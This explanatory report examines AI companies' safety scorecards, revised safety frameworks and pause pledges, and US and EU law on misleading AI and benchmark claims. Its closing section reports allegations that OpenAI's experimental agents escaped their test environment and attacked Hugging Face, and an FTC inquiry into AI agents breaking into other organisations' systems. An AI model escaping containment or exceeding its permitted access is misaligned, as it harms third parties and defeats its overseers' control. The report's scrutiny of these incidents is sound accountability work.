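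The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. If both had awarded points at random about half the time, they would have agreed on about 50%. They disagreed on an average of seven of each company's 30 criteria, often because the commitments were unclear. OpenAI met 25 criteria and Anthropic 24, so their order means little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple, which met four, is far too large for these disagreements to explain.

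Four criteria concerned watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, and companies that don't make models that generate these got all four points automatically. Those points are worth 13.3% of the total. Apple does make such models and got none of the four points, and its entire score was also 13.3%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The average score is 17% in the study's summary but 23% in its results table, because Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets 0% for this commitment in the text and 100% in the table. Either way, most companies had published nothing that earned a point.

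The researchers sometimes disagreed with companies' claims to have met a commitment. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues had already counted that material under public reporting, and they gave credit for information sharing only when the information went beyond public disclosure. It isn't clear from the White House text who is right.

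### What the safety frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had promised in their frameworks, not whether they kept those promises. They took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could lose points for leaving out something the Seoul commitments never required, so a score of 18% doesn't mean a company broke 82% of its promises.

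The clearest gap was in identifying new kinds of risk. Most frameworks cover a fixed list, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and no company described a proper process for finding others. All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Words such as "severe" often had no measurable meaning, which makes it hard to establish that a company has exceeded its own limit.

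Many frameworks leave important decisions open. For example, a company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps that commitment whether or not it pauses. The frameworks also often left unclear who could make or veto such a decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer.

Higher scores than these are achievable, since a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. However, such a framework might still describe bad procedures, because the criteria measure whether a commitment is present, not how well it would work. For example, a company could score well for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold was far too high.

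SaferAI also had a conflict of interest, which it disclosed. It had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and G42 came third with 24%. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they treated G42 generously.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes its index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to June 3 and sent it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute then averaged the grades in each of six areas and averaged the six results.

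Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta got a D+, Z.ai (the current name of Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies did worst on existential safety, where the best grade was a D+. This category covers plans for controlling future systems that might match or exceed human abilities.

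Small differences in these grades mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because it scored 0.02 points below the 2.3 needed for a C+. A slightly higher grade from one expert could have kept it at a C+. The individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

The index also partly measures whether companies share the institute's outlook. The ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is proven safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts have similar concerns. A panel with different views might have given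 different grades, though that doesn't make the experts' criticisms wrong.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. Customers can download Mistral's models and build in the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine them. Mistral argued that this is a check on a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. The objection has some force where the index credits safeguards that a company can apply only to a model it hosts itself. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint that Mistral lacks a full safety framework, because Mistral promised one in Seoul and releasing open models doesn't prevent it from writing one.

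### Disclosure is not conduct

All three scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so they can rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose company A keeps 90% of its promises but publishes evidence for only half of them, while company B keeps 60% and publishes evidence for all the ones it keeps. A scorer who relies on public documents will give A 45% and B 60%, although A has the better record. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore keep the other seven without publishing evidence and get no credit for them.

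Companies sometimes have good reason to withhold information, since publishing every detail of how they guard their model weights could help a thief. But for each criterion on weight security, public evidence showed that at least one company met it, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

The opposite error is to give a company credit for a promise it doesn't keep. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Its survey asks about matters that companies don't usually publish, such as protection for whistleblowers, but the answers also come from the companies, and only five of the nine replied.

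A missing report is one of the few breaches that outsiders can see for themselves. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The framework was still a draft, which partly excuses the omission, and xAI published a card that August.

Google had told the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, but it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published one some weeks later. Whether Google was late depends on whether an experimental model that the public can use counts as released. A more precise promise would have set a deadline, such as the day the first customer gets access.

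### Changing the promise

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Companies usually write their own safety frameworks and can change them at any time. A company that expects to miss a requirement can remove it first, and an auditor who checks against the current text will find nothing wrong.

xAI's framework shows how this can look from outside. The draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published a month after Grok 4's release, no longer contained them. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, and companies publish drafts in order to revise them. But anyone who read only the final version would not know that the model had crossed a line xAI once proposed.

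The most prominent revision is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also relies on regular risk reports, such as the one from August 2026.

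The argument for such a condition is that one company's pause doesn't stop the technology from advancing. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the most advanced models may come from less careful companies, and the careful one will have less influence over how the industry develops. A company that no longer intends to keep a promise also serves the public better by openly withdrawing it than by breaking it while it is still in place.

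The argument against making Anthropic's promise to pause depend on its lead is that the promise was meant to hold despite competition. A company with a large lead can pause with less risk of falling behind, so it hardly needs a pledge to do so. The condition also makes the policy harder to check. An auditor could previously have checked whether the safeguards were adequate and, if they were not, whether Anthropic had paused. Now the auditor must also judge how far ahead Anthropic is, which depends partly on rivals' unreleased models.

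The change may also conflict with what Anthropic promised in Seoul, where signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. Anthropic might reply that it sets those thresholds itself, and no organization has the authority to decide whether the change breaks the promise.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its experts wrote that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and it urges Anthropic to reverse its change. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the experts, claims in a comment published by the institute that companies are now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The revised policies do not prove this, since a company that no longer promises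 to pause may still decide to.

By summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the index, each statement applied only if the leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so outsiders can't check whether a company has kept to its position.

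Frameworks need to change as researchers learn more about the risks. But Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and they note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company publishes a list of changes with its reasons. Anyone checking a company should therefore save a dated copy of each version, so they can compare the company's conduct with the version in force when it trained the model and the version it originally asked the public to rely on.

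## What can the law do about a misleading claim?

A company usually faces no penalty just for breaking a voluntary pledge. But if it tells customers that it has kept the pledge, or that its model scored 90% on a test, it is making a factual claim, and the ordinary law on misleading advertising applies. American regulators have used that law against small AI companies. It is less clear how well it would work against the table of benchmark results that a leading developer publishes when it launches a model.

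### The American test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983) defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. "Material" means likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

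The FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement makes, so an advertisement can be deceptive even if every sentence is true. Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. But sellers aren't liable for every foolish reading. The FTC's example is "Danish pastry", which a few people might think comes from Denmark.

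The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone, which matters for benchmark claims because outsiders can rarely establish why a number is wrong. It also doesn't have to prove actual injury to consumers, according to a legal outline from ANA, an association of American advertisers. Evidence of intent still helps the FTC, because if a company meant readers to draw a certain conclusion, the FTC presumes that the conclusion was reasonable and that it mattered to buyers.

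Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, a duty known as substantiation. A company that advertises 98% accuracy without any evidence has therefore broken the law, even if a later test confirms the figure. How much evidence an advertiser needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do and what experts in the field consider adequate. An advertiser that writes "independent tests show" must have independent tests.

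### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. It claimed the tool was over 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). The FTC alleged that Workado lacked adequate evidence for this claim. The company had not built or trained the underlying model, which came from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, as summarised in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, the model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado's users mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, and the company had not tested the tool on such text.

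The FTC's evidence included a test in which the model scored 53% on general content. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* reports that the model correctly identified 53.2% of non-academic AI-written texts. An FTC official called this "no better than a coin toss", which is misleading because overall accuracy also depends on how often the model wrongly flags human writing. If it did so 2% of the time, to take an invented figure, it would correctly classify about 76% of an even mix of human and AI texts, which is much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss but still far below 98%.

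The FTC attributed the 53% figure to "independent testing", while CyberScoop traces it to data from the model's developers. Both descriptions can be right, since those developers were independent of Workado.

The FTC proposed a settlement with Workado in April 2025 and made it final that August. Workado may make claims about how well its AI-detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement and file compliance reports for several years. The proposed order also required Workado to publish a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim.

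The settlement did not include a fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it said in 2025 that each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088. No court examined the evidence. The FTC can issue a complaint if it has only a "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and Workado settled without formally admitting wrongdoing. The order therefore shows what the FTC considers deceptive but doesn't establish how accurate the detector was.

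### accessiBe and the web-accessibility standard

accessiBe sold a plug-in called accessWidget, which was supposed to make websites usable by people with disabilities. It claimed that the plug-in could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international technical standard. The law firm Hunton describes the claim in more detail. A single line of code would meet 30% of the requirements immediately, and an AI process would meet the other 70% within 48 hours.

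The FTC alleged that accessiBe's tool failed to make basic parts of websites, such as menus, headings, tables and images, comply with the standard. The FTC did not need to measure the tool's average performance, because one website the tool couldn't fix would disprove a claim about "any website". The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid reviews as independent opinions.

The FTC's final order of 2025 required accessiBe to pay $1 million. The company may not claim that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence to support the claim. It also may not pass off paid reviews as independent. This case also ended in a settlement, so no court decided how many customers' websites fell short or how much money those customers lost.

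The case matters for AI standards because the FTC treated conformance to a technical standard as a factual claim that needs proof. The same reasoning could apply to a company that advertises an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for a product the certificate doesn't cover, or to a customer of Delve that kept advertising an audit after learning that the auditor had done no real tests.

### Could a launch table be deceptive?

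Suppose the FTC examined the row of OpenAI's launch table that lists GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. OpenAI could easily substantiate the 99.9%, since ARC Prize got the same result in its own test, so the FTC would have to argue that listing the two numbers side by side implies that both models were tested under the same conditions. It would have some evidence that people read the row that way, because The Next Web's journalists did.

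The FTC would find it harder to show that the difference was material. Astra was far ahead of Sol even in the like-for-like test, so OpenAI could argue that no customer would have switched to Sol if they had known about the two harnesses. The FTC would have a stronger case against a misleading two-point lead over a cheaper rival, because correcting it might well change what people buy.

OpenAI could also point to its footnote about the harness, but whether that is enough depends partly on who the readers are. When an advertisement targets a particular group, such as doctors in the case of some drug advertisements, the FTC judges it by that group's knowledge. Software developers may be more likely than people choosing a chatbot subscription to know that harnesses matter and look for the footnote.

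A misleading claim can break the law even if the buyer is a business. Some of accessiBe's customers were businesses with websites. But a large company can test a model itself and negotiate a contract, so a regulator may see less need to protect it. The FTC is also more cautious about bringing a case when a product is cheap, often bought and easy to judge. Users can judge for themselves whether a chatbot writes good emails, but not whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

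Selective disclosure is especially hard to challenge because an omission is deceptive only if the missing information is needed to keep a claim or a reasonable expectation from being misleading. A developer that leads on three of ten benchmarks can truthfully report that it leads on those three. If it calls its model "the best at coding" while withholding the results of seven coding tests that it lost, the omission is much more likely to be deceptive. European law is stricter, at least on paper, because an advertisement that compares rival products must compare features that are both representative and verifiable.

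The Workado case gives regulators a better argument against a different fault, advertising a result from one setting as if it applied to another. For example, a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified substantiates a claim about that benchmark, but not a claim that the model "fixes 80% of your bugs".

### Error rates, benchmarks and investors

A Texas case involved a figure more like the benchmark results that developers publish when they launch a model. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that uses AI to summarise patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have deceived the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty.

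To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, as advertised, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The settlement did not establish the true rate.

For five years, Pieces' settlement with the attorney general requires it to explain what any metric or benchmark it advertises for its AI products means and how it calculated the figure. Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. A similar rule for the benchmark tables that developers publish when they launch models would force them to disclose many of the settings they now leave out. But the settlement binds only Pieces, and the attorney general did not have to prove his case.

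Customers can also sue. Buyers of Intel's Pentium 4 processor accused the company of manipulating benchmarks to make it look faster than competing chips. Intel denied this but settled in 2014, more than ten years after the purchases, and offered each eligible buyer $15. Competitors may be better placed than customers to sue over an AI benchmark, because the US Lanham Act lets them challenge false advertising that harms their business, and a rival developer can afford to rerun the tests.

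Private investors who sue for securities fraud normally must prove that a company knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sometimes bring a case for negligence alone. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which had claimed that its AI system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders. The SEC found that people had to help with the vast majority of orders. Presto did not admit or deny the findings and paid no fine.

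The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public, because investors can sue it over a material false statement in its registration documents without proving intent. Anthropic applied to go public on October 26, 2026, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). A misleading benchmark score or safety claim in registration documents could carry more legal risk than the same claim in a launch post.

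### Laws on statements about AI risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A false statement that a model can't help make biological weapons could break this law, but an inflated coding score would not.

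The law exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest developer can still break the law if it lacked reasonable grounds for its claim.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not mislead the public about whether they do. This makes some previously voluntary promises legally binding, although a vague framework is hard to violate. Companies can still weaken their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of any material change.

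Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI at least twice of breaking the law. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It admitted the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

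The other accusation concerns Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over a model, but had not published them. If the framework did promise such an assessment, failing to publish it could break the law even if the model was safe. Neither accusation is a finding by the attorney general or a court.

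New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties from January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois' SB 315 adds yearly independent audits, which could show whether a company follows its framework. California's auditor registry identifies who does such work, but a listing helps the public only if somebody checks the firms' competence and independence. The audits and the registry are both too new to judge by their results.

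The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company with worldwide revenue of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, far more than the maximum for a single violation in California. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

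| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | In force | $53,088 for each violation of a final order (2025 figure) | Many cases, including Workado and accessiBe |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | Apparently no public penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None possible yet |
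| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Apparently no public fine |

### The FTC inquiry and the lawsuits against OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On October 14 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

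The FTC's inquiry seems to be mainly about incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The FTC also requested marketing materials, so it may compare what the companies promised with what happened, but there is no sign that it is looking at benchmark scores. OpenAI said it would cooperate, and Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models. Infobae reported that, as of November 4, the FTC had announced no formal action against either company.

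On October 14, eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own court. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that they accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and exposing children to harm. The states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them.

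California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the test environment. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. OpenAI also said it had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

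The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair-competition law also covers conduct that other laws prohibit, so SB 53 could still be relevant. If the case goes ahead, the state can use the court's powers to obtain OpenAI's monitoring logs and internal messages, which would show what staff knew about the escaped agents and when.
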